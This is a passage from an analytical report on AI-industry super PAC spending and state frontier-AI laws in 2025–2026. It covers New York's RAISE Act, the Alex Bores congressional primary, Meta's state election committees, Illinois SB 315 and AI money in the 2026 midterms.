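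The best evidence would be Anthropic's response to a bill that hurt it more than its competitors, or to a proposed exemption that helped open models without adding much risk. The capture theory would look weak if Anthropic still supported strict rules, and strong if it lobbied for tests that only its own methods could pass. The policies it has backed so far count against the simple claim that it wants to crush start-ups, but they do not rule out that it wants to make the frontier harder to enter. Under Carpenter and Moss's test, even that would count as capture only if the resulting policy also worked against the public interest.

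### One small donor class

Campaign Legal Center objects to both camps. It groups Anthropic, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz together as "an incredibly small group" with a direct interest in how the government regulates AI. On this view, their disagreement about safety rules matters little, because their money lets them decide which disagreements candidates hear about. Many people care more about losing their jobs or about nearby data centers. A Gallup poll that the organization cites found that 70% of Americans opposed data centers in their area.

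Some of its wording is too broad. It describes the $180 million in gifts as an open effort to elect sympathetic candidates, but Anthropic says its $40 million cannot be used that way. It also lists OpenAI as a donor, while OpenAI says it has given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. These corrections matter for judging the companies themselves, but they weaken the main criticism less, because leaders of both companies personally gave large sums.

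Public First's defenders can reply that the alternative was to let Leading the Future spend unopposed. Cohen said he gave to counteract as much of the industry's political spending as he could, and Anthropic made a similar argument in February. The two networks also want substantially different laws, so grouping their donors together hides a choice that matters to the public. This is a good defense of giving money under the present rules but a weaker defense of the rules themselves, because a legislator who needs one group of AI donors for protection against another still depends on AI donors.

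## The campaign against Alex Bores in New York's 12th District

The two networks fought each other most directly over Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly. Bores has a master's degree in machine learning and worked at Palantir and several start-ups before entering politics. In 2025 he sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and by November he was running for Congress.

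### What the RAISE Act first required

State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Senate version on March 27, 2025. Its original text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), resembled SB 1047. It prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", required yearly outside audits and protected employees who reported dangers. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to result from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that did something criminal with little human involvement.

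The bill that the legislature passed in June no longer included the audits or the employee protections. It kept the ban on dangerous releases and required developers to publish a safety protocol, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The theft of a model or the failure of a safeguard could count as an incident if it clearly raised the risk of critical harm, so a company might have had to report it before anyone was hurt.

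The legislature also changed the fines. The first version capped them at 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models, and at 15% for later violations. The version that passed capped them at $10 million and $30 million instead. This raised the maximum fine for developers that had spent less than $200 million and lowered it for those that had spent more, which helped the largest companies.

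Much of the industry still opposed the bill. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, told legislators the bill was "unworkable", according to *Parents call for New York governor to sign landmark AI safety bill*. Tech:NYC, a trade group representing Google and Meta, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto it, and Bores said Andreessen Horowitz was calling legislators, the National Law Review reported. Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, concentrated their state lobbying on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

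The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, signed New York lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. One contract paid for "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media. The network also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other state bills. Some universities joined technology companies in a smaller ad campaign that cost between $17,000 and $25,000, according to Feedbagel's *New York's AI Safety Bill Weakened*. Transformer cites polling in which 84% of New Yorkers supported the legislation.

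### What Hochul signed

A New York governor can demand changes to a bill the legislature has already passed. The governor signs the original, and in return legislative leaders introduce a second bill that amends it. Hochul has done this with about one in seven bills sent to her, more than any of her predecessors, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation.

In early December 2025, Hochul proposed replacing the entire RAISE Act with nearly the exact text of California's SB 53, according to Lapowsky's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. After negotiations, she signed the original bill on December 19 on the condition that legislators amend it. She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

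| Provision | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended law, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | More than $100 million spent on training frontier models | Same | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties only with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Severe harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
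| Release | Prohibited if an unreasonable risk of severe harm remains | Same | No prohibition |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours, including some incidents that hurt nobody | Same | 72 hours, mostly after actual harm; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Employee protections | Yes | None | None |
| Maximum fine | 5% of training costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

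The revenue threshold exempts companies that train powerful models but earn little revenue. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. According to Lapowsky, the rewrite also dropped a clause on smaller models trained with the help of larger ones, which the sponsors had included to cover companies like China's DeepSeek.

Still, the final law is stricter than SB 53 in a few respects. It gives developers less time to report incidents than California does, which allows 15 days for most of them. The amending bill published by the New York State Legislature also creates an office within the Department of Financial Services to run the law, and large developers pay its costs. Large developers that are privately held must tell the office who owns 5% or more of the company.

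### The race

New York's 12th District covers midtown Manhattan, the Upper West Side and the Upper East Side. Two-thirds of its registered voters are Democrats, so the Democratic primary was likely to decide who replaced Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman. Bores's main opponent was Micah Lasher, another Assembly member and a former aide to Nadler. The other main candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy; George Conway, a former Republican lawyer known for attacking Trump; and Nina Schwalbe, a public health expert.

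On November 17, 2025, Leading the Future announced that Bores was its first target. Its leaders said his "ideological and politically motivated legislation" would hamper the country's lead in AI, according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Bores (2026) wrote in an op-ed that the group first pledged to spend "millions" against him, then raised the figure to at least $10 million three weeks later. Common Dreams reported that he presented the opposition as evidence of his qualifications, saying that if AI companies were afraid of regulators who understood their business, "they are telling on themselves".

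Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, spent nearly $120,000 in December on its first ad, which was about AI and attacked the RAISE Act as part of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". In January, Think Big turned to immigration, spending $326,000 on an ad about Bores's work at Palantir, which supplies technology to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to City & State (2026). The narrator said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech" (Wright, *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*).

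Bores, who says he left Palantir over its immigration work, sent Think Big a cease-and-desist letter calling its statements false and defamatory. The ad was a strange attack from a group whose supporters included Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, but it was aimed at Manhattan Democrats, who probably cared more about ICE than about AI incident reports. Bores had predicted in an interview for *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) that the attacks would have little to do with AI policy.

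The attacks also made Bores unusually well known for a state legislator. In *AI tried to bury this politician*, Nguyen suggested in May that he might be the real winner of the fight. His supporters used the threat to recruit donors and volunteers. One appeal, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, argued that Leading the Future wanted to destroy one safety-minded politician to frighten the rest. Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen said his decision to pledge money for Bores "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*). OpenAI says it has never funded Leading the Future.

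By mid-June, Public First had spent more than $6 million on Bores through one of its arms. This support allowed Leading the Future and his rivals to present him as the candidate with corporate backing. "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic," Schlossberg told him. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five ads in one commercial break during a June debate were about Bores. In the first, Think Big claimed that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. The other two supported him, and one used a robotic voice to play the AI super PAC trying to destroy him.

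*How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) described Bores and Lasher as the front-runners, citing an Emerson College poll. The supporter's appeal called the polls "neck and neck" but said that prediction markets gave Bores only a 41% chance.

Lasher won on June 23. With 87% of ballots counted, he had 40,106 votes (39.1%) to Bores's 35,822 (35%), according to Strauss (2026), in *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*. Schlossberg came a distant third, and he and the remaining candidates shared about 26%.

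### How much outside groups spent

Published totals for AI spending on the race range from $21.3 million to $27.4 million, mainly because some cover only the two large networks while others include every AI-related super PAC that helped Bores. The highest total comes from AInauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*, a summary of reporting in The Verge. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the same figures in round numbers, and *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) counts only the two networks.

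| Source | Against Bores | For Bores | Groups counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues, June 17 | $7.6 million | More than $10 million, plus Larsen's pledge | Leading the Future; groups partly funded by Anthropic |
| Rogelberg, June 26 | $8 million | $19 million | All AI-related super PACs |
| AInauten, after the primary | $8.15 million | $19.26 million | All AI-related super PACs |
| Sledge, October 29 | $21.3 million for both sides together | – | Leading the Future and Public First |
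| Stan, November 5 | More than $8.1 million | About $15 million | Leading the Future and Public First |

The sources agree closely on Leading the Future's spending but not on Public First's. Subtracting $8.15 million from Sledge's total leaves about $13.2 million for Public First, almost $2 million less than the $15 million Stan reports. Sledge and Stan may have counted different committees as part of the network. Stan's figure fits the overall total of $19.26 million a little better, since adding $3.5 million from Larsen and almost $300,000 from Guardrails Alliance brings it to $18.8 million. If the lower figure is right, other groups spent another $2.3 million, which is also possible.

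AI money therefore favored Bores by more than two to one, and his allies spent about $540 for each vote he had in the election-night count. But this comparison leaves out Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor and Lasher's former boss, who put $10 million behind Lasher, according to Rogelberg. Because of contribution limits, nearly all of that must have gone to an outside group. Together, Bloomberg and Leading the Future put about $18 million into supporting Lasher or opposing Bores, roughly as much as Bores's side spent.

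### Why Bores lost

With 87% of ballots counted, Bores trailed Lasher by 4,284 votes. He would have led if about 2,150 of Lasher's voters had chosen him instead, or if he had persuaded a sixth of the people who voted for other candidates. With a margin that small, any one of several factors could have caused his defeat.

The attack ads may explain Bores's loss, since $8 million of advertising could plausibly have moved 2% of the voters in one district. But the attacks also brought him publicity and a large part of the $19 million spent on his behalf. His popularity "surged" after Leading the Future targeted him, according to *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026). The overall effect of the attacks depends on how Bores would have done if neither network had entered the race. He would have been a little-known legislator running against Nadler's preferred successor, and he might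 well have lost by more.

Lasher also had strong local support. Nadler, Bloomberg and Hochul, who had all employed him, endorsed him, as did many of the district's Democratic clubs. Carolyn Maloney, who used to represent much of the East Side, backed Bores, but Nadler had beaten her in 2022 after new maps combined their districts.

Endorsements from the party establishment did little to help candidates elsewhere in the city that night. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) reports that two sitting members of Congress lost their primaries. In a third district, the retiring congresswoman's choice also lost. Mayor Zohran Mamdani supported all three winners but stayed out of the 12th District race. Candidates in some of those other races also disagreed over Israel, while Lasher and Bores held similar views on it. Lasher therefore did not face the kind of opponent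 who defeated establishment candidates elsewhere.

The crowded field may also have mattered. The candidate with the most votes wins a New York congressional primary, even with 39%. Voters who wanted a fresh face might have chosen Bores if Schlossberg had not been running, but Conway and Schwalbe could have taken older, more traditional voters from Lasher. Without a survey of second choices, it is impossible to say whether the crowded field helped Bores or Lasher.

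Some voters may also have resented the outside money. Lasher clearly thought so, because he used his victory speech to tell the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either of them. Resentment would have hurt Bores more than Lasher, since the argument was over who controlled Bores. Some of the $19 million would then have paid for ads that made Leading the Future's "bought and sold" message more believable. This is guesswork, though, since a victory speech is poor evidence of why people voted for the winner.

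Lasher's local ties are probably the best single explanation for the result. Rogelberg writes that Lasher was expected to win, and his connections existed before either network spent anything. But one result cannot show how many votes the ads changed, because there was no similar district without ads to compare it with. The race is also a poor test of whether the industry can defeat supporters of AI regulation in general, because the other leading candidate supported it too.

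### What the industry gained

If Leading the Future wanted to elect someone with different views on AI policy, it got very little for its $8 million. Lasher had supported the RAISE Act and campaigned on AI safety, and after winning he promised to pursue much the same agenda as Bores. A week before the primary, Public First's Brad Carson called Lasher "very good on AI issues too" and said, "We win either way." But Carson had a motive to play down a possible loss, and he would have had little reason to spend millions on one candidate if he thought the two were interchangeable.

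Bores and Lasher might have voted alike on AI safety in Congress, but Bores could probably also have drafted a federal safety bill himself and explained it to colleagues who knew little about how AI models are trained. Lasher may vote for such a bill without writing it. If the attacks did keep Bores out of Congress, they helped companies that want weaker rules, because he was likely to write safety legislation.

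Deterring other politicians might be worth much more. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PAC strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". In his view, Leading the Future wanted politicians to know that it would target anyone who pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to know that it would support those who did. Kovacevich is well informed but not neutral, because his group had asked Hochul to veto the RAISE Act.

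After June, a legislator considering a strict AI bill could expect, based on Bores's race, both $8 million in attacks and $19 million in support. That is less frightening than what Katie Porter faced from Fairshake, but it might still discourage someone who would rather campaign on another issue, such as housing.

There is little sign that the campaign against Bores frightened other legislators. The Illinois legislature later passed SB 315, which requires the outside audits that New York had dropped. Lasher, who saw the attacks on Bores at closer range than almost anyone, kept supporting regulation. No legislator appears to have said publicly that they abandoned a bill because of Bores, although few would admit it. The industry may have been more discouraged than the legislators. Sledge suggests that the New York primary forced it to step back from public view, and Kovacevich thought another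 fight like it was unlikely.

The best evidence of deterrence dates from six months before the vote and concerns Hochul, who was running for reelection in 2026. Leading the Future released its first ad against Bores the same week news of her rewrite came out. An anonymous source who had seen the changes told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Sources also told Lapowsky that the rewrite went further than Tech:NYC had been asking for, which is hard to explain by ordinary local industry lobbying alone.

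But other things influenced her too. San Francisco Public Press reports that Leading the Future donated to her campaign, while Bores had held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for her. Sources suggested to The American Prospect that she delayed her decision so she could collect as much money as possible from both sides. Her spokesperson said that donations had no effect on government decisions. Trump was also preparing an order against state AI laws, so copying a law already in force in California may have looked safer than defending a new one.

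Hochul said that matching California created a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that she never publicly explained why she wanted the stricter rules removed, and thinks the likely reason was that the California model seemed less exposed to "industry blowback". If so, fear of the industry affected the law. Leading the Future had spent only about $120,000 on ads against Bores before Hochul signed the bill. The other $8 million, spent afterward, led to no comparable change in policy.

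## Meta's super PACs and spending on state legislatures

While Leading the Future and Public First spent on congressional races, Meta put its election money into state races. The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois passed the first American laws on frontier AI developers, so a company that wants looser rules has good reason to care who wins state seats. Money also goes much further in a state race than in a congressional one.

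*Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that spending on California's legislative races had passed $128 million by October 29, compared with $74.2 million in 2022. These figures appear to cover only outside groups. The $128 million averages about $1.3 million for each of the 80 Assembly and 20 Senate seats on the ballot. The typical state race probably costs well below that average, because a few very expensive contests pull it up. AI-related super PACs spent $27 million on a single House primary, which Bores lost. An individual may give a California legislative candidate no more than $5,900 per election, so a committee with $1 million to spend can easily outspend the candidates.

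### Meta's committees

Meta announced a super PAC called the American Technology Excellence Project on September 23, 2025, six days before Newsom signed SB 53. It promised "tens of millions" of dollars for state candidates from both parties, according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025). Republican operative Brian Baker and the Democratic consulting firm Hilltop Public Solutions were to run the super PAC. Meta justified it by citing more than 1,100 AI-related bills introduced in 2025, CIO Dive reported.

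Meta now lists four such committees on its website. Forge the Future Project has supported Republicans in Texas, and Making Our Tomorrow has supported Democrats in Illinois. Leading the Future similarly has one arm for each party. Meta's fourth committee is Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. News reports usually call these committees super PACs, but Meta classes them as 527 organizations, after the section of the tax code for groups that exist mainly to influence elections. Unlike a 501(c)(4), a 527 has to name its donors.

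Meta and Google also jointly fund California Leads, which is not among the four. It supports candidates who focus on "real-world solutions rather than ideological fights", according to *These are the nine most expensive races for California Legislature* (Wolffe, 2026). The figures below for the other groups come from Texas filings described by Waltens in the conservative outlet Texas Scorecard, from IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard* and from *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026).

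| Committee | Paid in or promised | Spent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Technology Excellence Project | "Tens of millions" promised, September 2025 | – | Axios |
| Forge the Future Project, Texas | $1.365 million from Meta in February 2026 | More than $1.2 million before the March primary | Waltens |
| Making Our Tomorrow, Illinois | – | About $750,000 on four primaries, March 2026 | IPM Newsroom |
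| California Leads, shared with Google | – | $17 million on the 2026 legislative races | Wolffe |

Some reported figures for Meta are much larger. The Weaker Party's *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (2026), which reproduces a Houston Chronicle article, puts Meta's investment in Forge the Future at $45 million. That may be what Meta set aside for many states, while the Texas filing covers one state over a short period. At the rate Meta spent per race in Illinois, $45 million would pay for about 240 races.

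### Company money and personal money

Meta funds its super PACs with corporate money, so it cannot argue, as OpenAI could of Greg Brockman, that an executive gave his own money. Meta's head of global policy oversees the contributions, a committee of independent directors oversees the policy behind them, and the company publishes a list of contributions twice a year. It is therefore easier for outsiders to identify who funds Meta's super PACs than who funds Public First.

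The money belongs to Meta's shareholders, some of whom may dislike how the company uses it. They can do little to stop it because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes. Meta says that executives' personal preferences do not influence its contributions, but Zuckerberg could still have the final say, so this case differs less from Brockman's than it appears to.

A company's motive is easier to establish than an individual's. Meta says it supports candidates whose positions fit its "public policy views and business interests" and that it never gives expecting something in return. Tiffany Muller, who leads the campaign-finance group End Citizens United, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI-aligned super PACs are "expecting a return on that investment". Meta and Muller can both be right, because a company can gain a good deal by helping elect people who already agree with it, without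 asking anyone for a favor.

### Where the Texas money went

Forge the Future spent about $495,000, or 40% of its money for Texas candidates, on Kelly Hancock, a candidate for comptroller. The comptroller has no vote on AI bills but collects the state's taxes and certifies data centers for a sales tax exemption. The group also spent between $152,000 and $194,000 on each of three state Senate candidates. It spent roughly $215,000 in total on eight House incumbents, with amounts ranging from about $9,000 to $38,000. Sums that small would rarely decide a race, but they might still earn an incumbent's goodwill.

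The Hancock ad discussed low taxes and did not mention AI or data centers. Meta has large data centers in Texas, and officials there disagree about whether to regulate them, according to The Texas Tribune. Waltens notes that Meta has not published its legislative priorities for the state, and that lawmakers expect to revisit AI and data centers in their next session. Data centers probably explain this spending better than rules on frontier models do, especially since much of it went to a candidate for a tax office.

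### A defeat in Chicago

Making Our Tomorrow supported four candidates in the Illinois legislative primaries of March 17, 2026, and only one, Paul Kendrick, won. Another was Jaime Andrade, a sitting state representative from a heavily Democratic Chicago district, who lost 56% to 44% to Miguel Alvelo-Rivera, an organizer backed by the Chicago Teachers Union.

Andrade lost by 12 points even though his side had about eight times as much money as Alvelo-Rivera. Capitol Fax's *Money can't buy me love* (2026) reports that he raised $1.1 million in 2026 on top of $214,000 he already had, and that groups run by Meta, DraftKings and a local business network spent more than $840,000 to help him. Alvelo-Rivera had about $268,000.

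Meta's share of the money in this race can only be estimated. The two campaigns and Andrade's outside supporters together had about $2.4 million. The DraftKings group accounted for more than $220,000 of the outside money, according to In These Times' *Betting Against Increased Taxes, DraftKings Is Spending Big on Illinois State Races*. That leaves at most about $620,000 of the outside money for Meta and the local network combined, so Meta's share of the total was no more than about a quarter. If Meta divided its $750,000 evenly among its four candidates, it spent $187,500 on Andrade, or about 8% of the total. Any outside spending for Alvelo-Rivera would lower Meta's share.

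The result is hard to blame on Meta's name. The sports betting companies' super PAC also supported all three of Meta's losing candidates, and its candidates won seven of their ten races that night. Voters in some districts evidently did not much mind corporate money, or did not notice it.

### A victory in Southern California

Meta did better in Assembly District 67, which covers parts of Los Angeles and Orange counties. Ada Briceño, a labor leader, had the California Democratic Party's endorsement, and her own campaign's polling in April 2026 put her well ahead of her nearest Democratic rival, Cerritos city council member Mark Pulido. Between April 9 and the June 2 primary, interest groups spent $9.2 million attacking Briceño and promoting Pulido. Most of it came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Ripple co-founder Chris Larsen.

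That was about seven times the average outside spending on a California legislative seat and 15 times the $600,000 that Pulido's own campaign spent. Two card rooms spent $500,000 supporting Briceño. Pulido advanced from the primary and won the seat in November. Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido survived the primary only because of the money spent against her, which she put at $10 million. Her claim is plausible, even though losing candidates often say such things and campaigns tend to publicize only their good polls. Few voters know much about state Assembly candidates, and the spending was enormous for such a race.

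This may be a real case of selection, but what it selected for is unclear. Neither candidate had served in the legislature, so neither had a voting record on state AI bills. Airbnb has no obvious stake in how developers test frontier models, and Larsen had put millions into supporting Bores, whose primary came three weeks later. These donors probably shared a preference for business-friendly Democrats over union allies. A union ally might be more willing to vote for limits on AI in the workplace, but that is weak evidence of how she would vote on safety audits.

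Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper were the main funders of Grow California, which describes itself as a counterweight to union spending. It spent $24 million on the legislative races, more than California Leads did. Wolffe (2026) found in *Big Tech spending reshapes California Legislature in 2026 election* that the two groups accounted for 30% of all independent expenditures on those races. At least nine business-backed Democrats won seats after technology companies and investors spent at least $50 million. A Meta-funded committee helped one winner, Fresno council member Annalisa Perea, according to Wolffe.

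Unions spent about as much as the companies in some races. In the primary for Assembly District 35, California Leads spent $516,000 supporting Andrae Gonzales, while union committees spent at least $474,000 opposing him or supporting Ana Palacio, according to data from CalMatters, a nonprofit news site.

The technology donors also lost some expensive races. In Assembly District 12, north of San Francisco, a super PAC funded by two Silicon Valley billionaires spent nearly $4 million supporting the opponent of Jackie Elward, a union-backed Democrat. Elward won after making the money a campaign issue, according to KQED's *Across California, Big Tech Spending Led to Election Wins* (2026). Meta did not fund that super PAC. KQED also quotes analysts who say that technology groups mostly won by supporting Democrats in safe Democratic districts. A Democrat in such a district can still face a competitive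 race against another Democrat in November, because California sends the top two primary finishers to the general election regardless of party.

### The governor's race

Governors have affected frontier AI laws more than any single legislator has. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Hochul had the RAISE Act rewritten. A donor might therefore get more from one sympathetic governor than from nine new Assembly members.

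Technology investors placed some of their hopes in California on Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that he had not gained the momentum he expected, and that his ties to the industry worried unions and some Democratic voters. After the June primaries, KQED concluded that most of technology donors' preferred candidates, up and down the ballot, had fallen short. In November, Wolffe judged the donors' results in the legislative races much more favorably. The two judgments cover different contests, and some of the weakest candidates had presumably lost before November.

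### Which laws Meta wanted changed

Meta has opposed rules on frontier models. It criticized SB 1047 in 2024, and it belongs to the AI Alliance, which called the RAISE Act unworkable. But only a small fraction of the 1,100 bills Meta complained about concerned frontier developers, and Meta has many other reasons to spend on state politics.

Its website lists AI, children's safety, privacy, data and physical infrastructure among its policy priorities. Meta complains that lawmakers around the world are passing a "patchwork" of children's safety laws, and it wants app stores to verify users' ages and get parents' approval for downloads. That would shift much of the work to Apple and Google, which run the main app stores. Since Google also funds California Leads, the two companies probably did not create the committee to pass such a law. They are more likely to agree about data centers, or about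 general limits on AI.

Rules on chatbots and rules on frontier models are easily confused because both are called "AI regulation". A law that restricts what a chatbot may discuss with a 14-year-old would affect products that Meta sells advertising around, but it would not require anyone to check whether a model can help build a biological weapon. Meta might fight such a law hard and care much less about rules on frontier models. Its election spending is therefore decent evidence that it wants legislators who are friendly to technology companies, but weak evidence that it was trying to stop safety audits.

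### The 2026 sessions in Illinois and California

Two months after Meta's poor election results in Illinois, the legislature passed SB 315, the strictest state law on frontier developers so far. The Senate approved it overwhelmingly on May 21 (Capitol News Illinois, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*), and the House followed on May 27 (The X Radio, *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. He complained that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

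SB 315 covers the same large developers as the California and New York laws and, like them, requires safety plans and incident reports. It is also the first state law to require these developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026).

The industry still got part of what it wanted. Its lobbyists had urged legislators to stay close to what other states had done, and most of SB 315 follows the California and New York model. The law also bars local governments in Illinois from regulating AI, so companies won't face separate rules in Chicago, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the bill, according to ChatAI's *Illinois Could Become First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits*. The industry seems to have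 influenced the law through access to legislators, and the result includes more oversight than the California and New York laws.

Meta's spending in the primaries could not have changed who voted on SB 315, because the winners would not take their seats until January 2027. It could have influenced the bill only by making sitting legislators grateful or nervous, and the lopsided Senate vote suggests that it worried few of them.

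The same problem of timing applies in California. SB 53 already covered frontier developers there, and Johnson and Kimelman report that technology companies spent part of the 2026 session trying to shape half a dozen data center bills. Pulido and the other new Democrats had no vote in that session, which ended in August. Sitting legislators had almost three months after the June primary to think about what had happened to Briceño, so deterrence was possible. Showing it would require finding bills that their authors dropped or softened that summer without another good reason.

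The new members will get their first chance to vote on frontier AI in the next session. Even if they vote to weaken SB 53, the spending will explain the result only if Briceño and the other losing candidates would have voted to leave the law unchanged.

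## AI money in the November 2026 general election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, 2026, and most of the candidates whom AI super PACs had backed in close races lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow 2026) partly attributes the Democratic victories to voter anger over data centers. The losses are poor evidence of whether the super PACs' ads worked, because the groups had put very little money into close general elections and nearly all the losing candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for their party.

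### What the super PACs spent

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to White's tracker, cited in Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026). That is about 2% of all outside spending on House and Senate races, which Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* puts at $3.69 billion.

Several other totals have been reported. Those below also draw on Gage's *The AI factions* (2026), Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026), and The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026).

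| What the total covers | Amount | Through | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI super PACs, 68 seats | $79 million | Early November | Sataua, from White's tracker |
| All AI super PACs | $72.3 million: $27.9 million from the industry's side, $44.4 million from groups wanting stricter rules | November 6 | Gage, from Transformer's tracker |
| Industry's side only | More than $29 million: $18.5 million on Republicans, $11 million on Democrats | Late October | Rouhandeh |
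| Leading the Future and Public First, primaries | $50.7 million | All primaries | The Intercept |
| Leading the Future and Public First, general election | $8.5 million: $7.4 million and $1.1 million | October 26 | The Intercept; Bot Mutiny |
| Leading the Future, general election | About $10 million | Election Day | Stan, citing Wired |

The first two totals differ by $6.7 million. About a quarter of the gap comes from one candidate, Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, for whom White's tracker shows $4.8 million and Transformer's shows $3.2 million.

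Groups that want stricter rules outspent the industry's side by about three to two, even though Leading the Future had raised more than Public First. Much of the gap came from the Bores primary in New York, without which the two sides spent roughly $25 million and $20 million. These figures leave out the nonprofits on both sides and everything Meta spent on state races, so they do not show that the industry as a whole spent less on politics.

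### Why so little went to contested general elections

Sledge compared FEC records with independent race ratings and found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October. The share is low partly because the total includes the primaries. Leading the Future and Public First had spent $59.2 million by then, so 5% is about $3 million. Leading the Future spent about $2.3 million of that, or 31% of its general-election money, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings. All of its spending on competitive races went to Graham's race.

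About a third of the two networks' general-election spending went to contested races. Most of their primary spending went to races whose outcome was in doubt. The networks were therefore willing to enter close races, but mostly avoided those between a Democrat and a Republican.

Sledge and the observers he interviewed think public anger about AI scared the networks off. They may be right, but neither network has confirmed it, and Leading the Future had other reasons to stay out. A group that wants allies in both parties takes a risk when it spends on the races that decide control of Congress, because the winning party may remember who opposed it. Advertising also tends to matter more in primaries, where voters cannot rely on party labels. The network still had $34 million, so a lack of money did not keep it out.

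Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that AI groups may be spending on the safe seats to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a few members can be enough to stop a bill. Such spending would aim to gain access to members rather than influence who wins, so election results cannot show whether it worked.

### The races that tested the money

In *Election results*, White calls a race competitive if forecasters rated it a toss-up or only leaning toward one party. The sums below come mainly from White and Sataua and cover the whole cycle unless marked otherwise in the table. ABF stands for Alliance for a Better Future.

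| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| North Carolina 1st | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her, general | Lost, about 46.8% to 50.1% |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost, about 45.7% to 51.5% |
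| Florida 25th | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D); Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Colorado 8th | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), primary | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
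| Michigan Senate | ABF: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | ABF: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | ABF: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | ABF and any allies: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |

The AI industry spent far more on South Carolina's race than on any other competitive general election. The day after the election, White put the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million, while Sataua cited $4,801,981 from White's own tracker. The higher figure combines two parts of Leading the Future's network, American Mission and Building the Future. The lower one may leave out Building the Future or some late reports. Some of the money had helped Graham win her primary runoff, so not all of it was spent against Annie Andrews, the Democrat who beat her in November.

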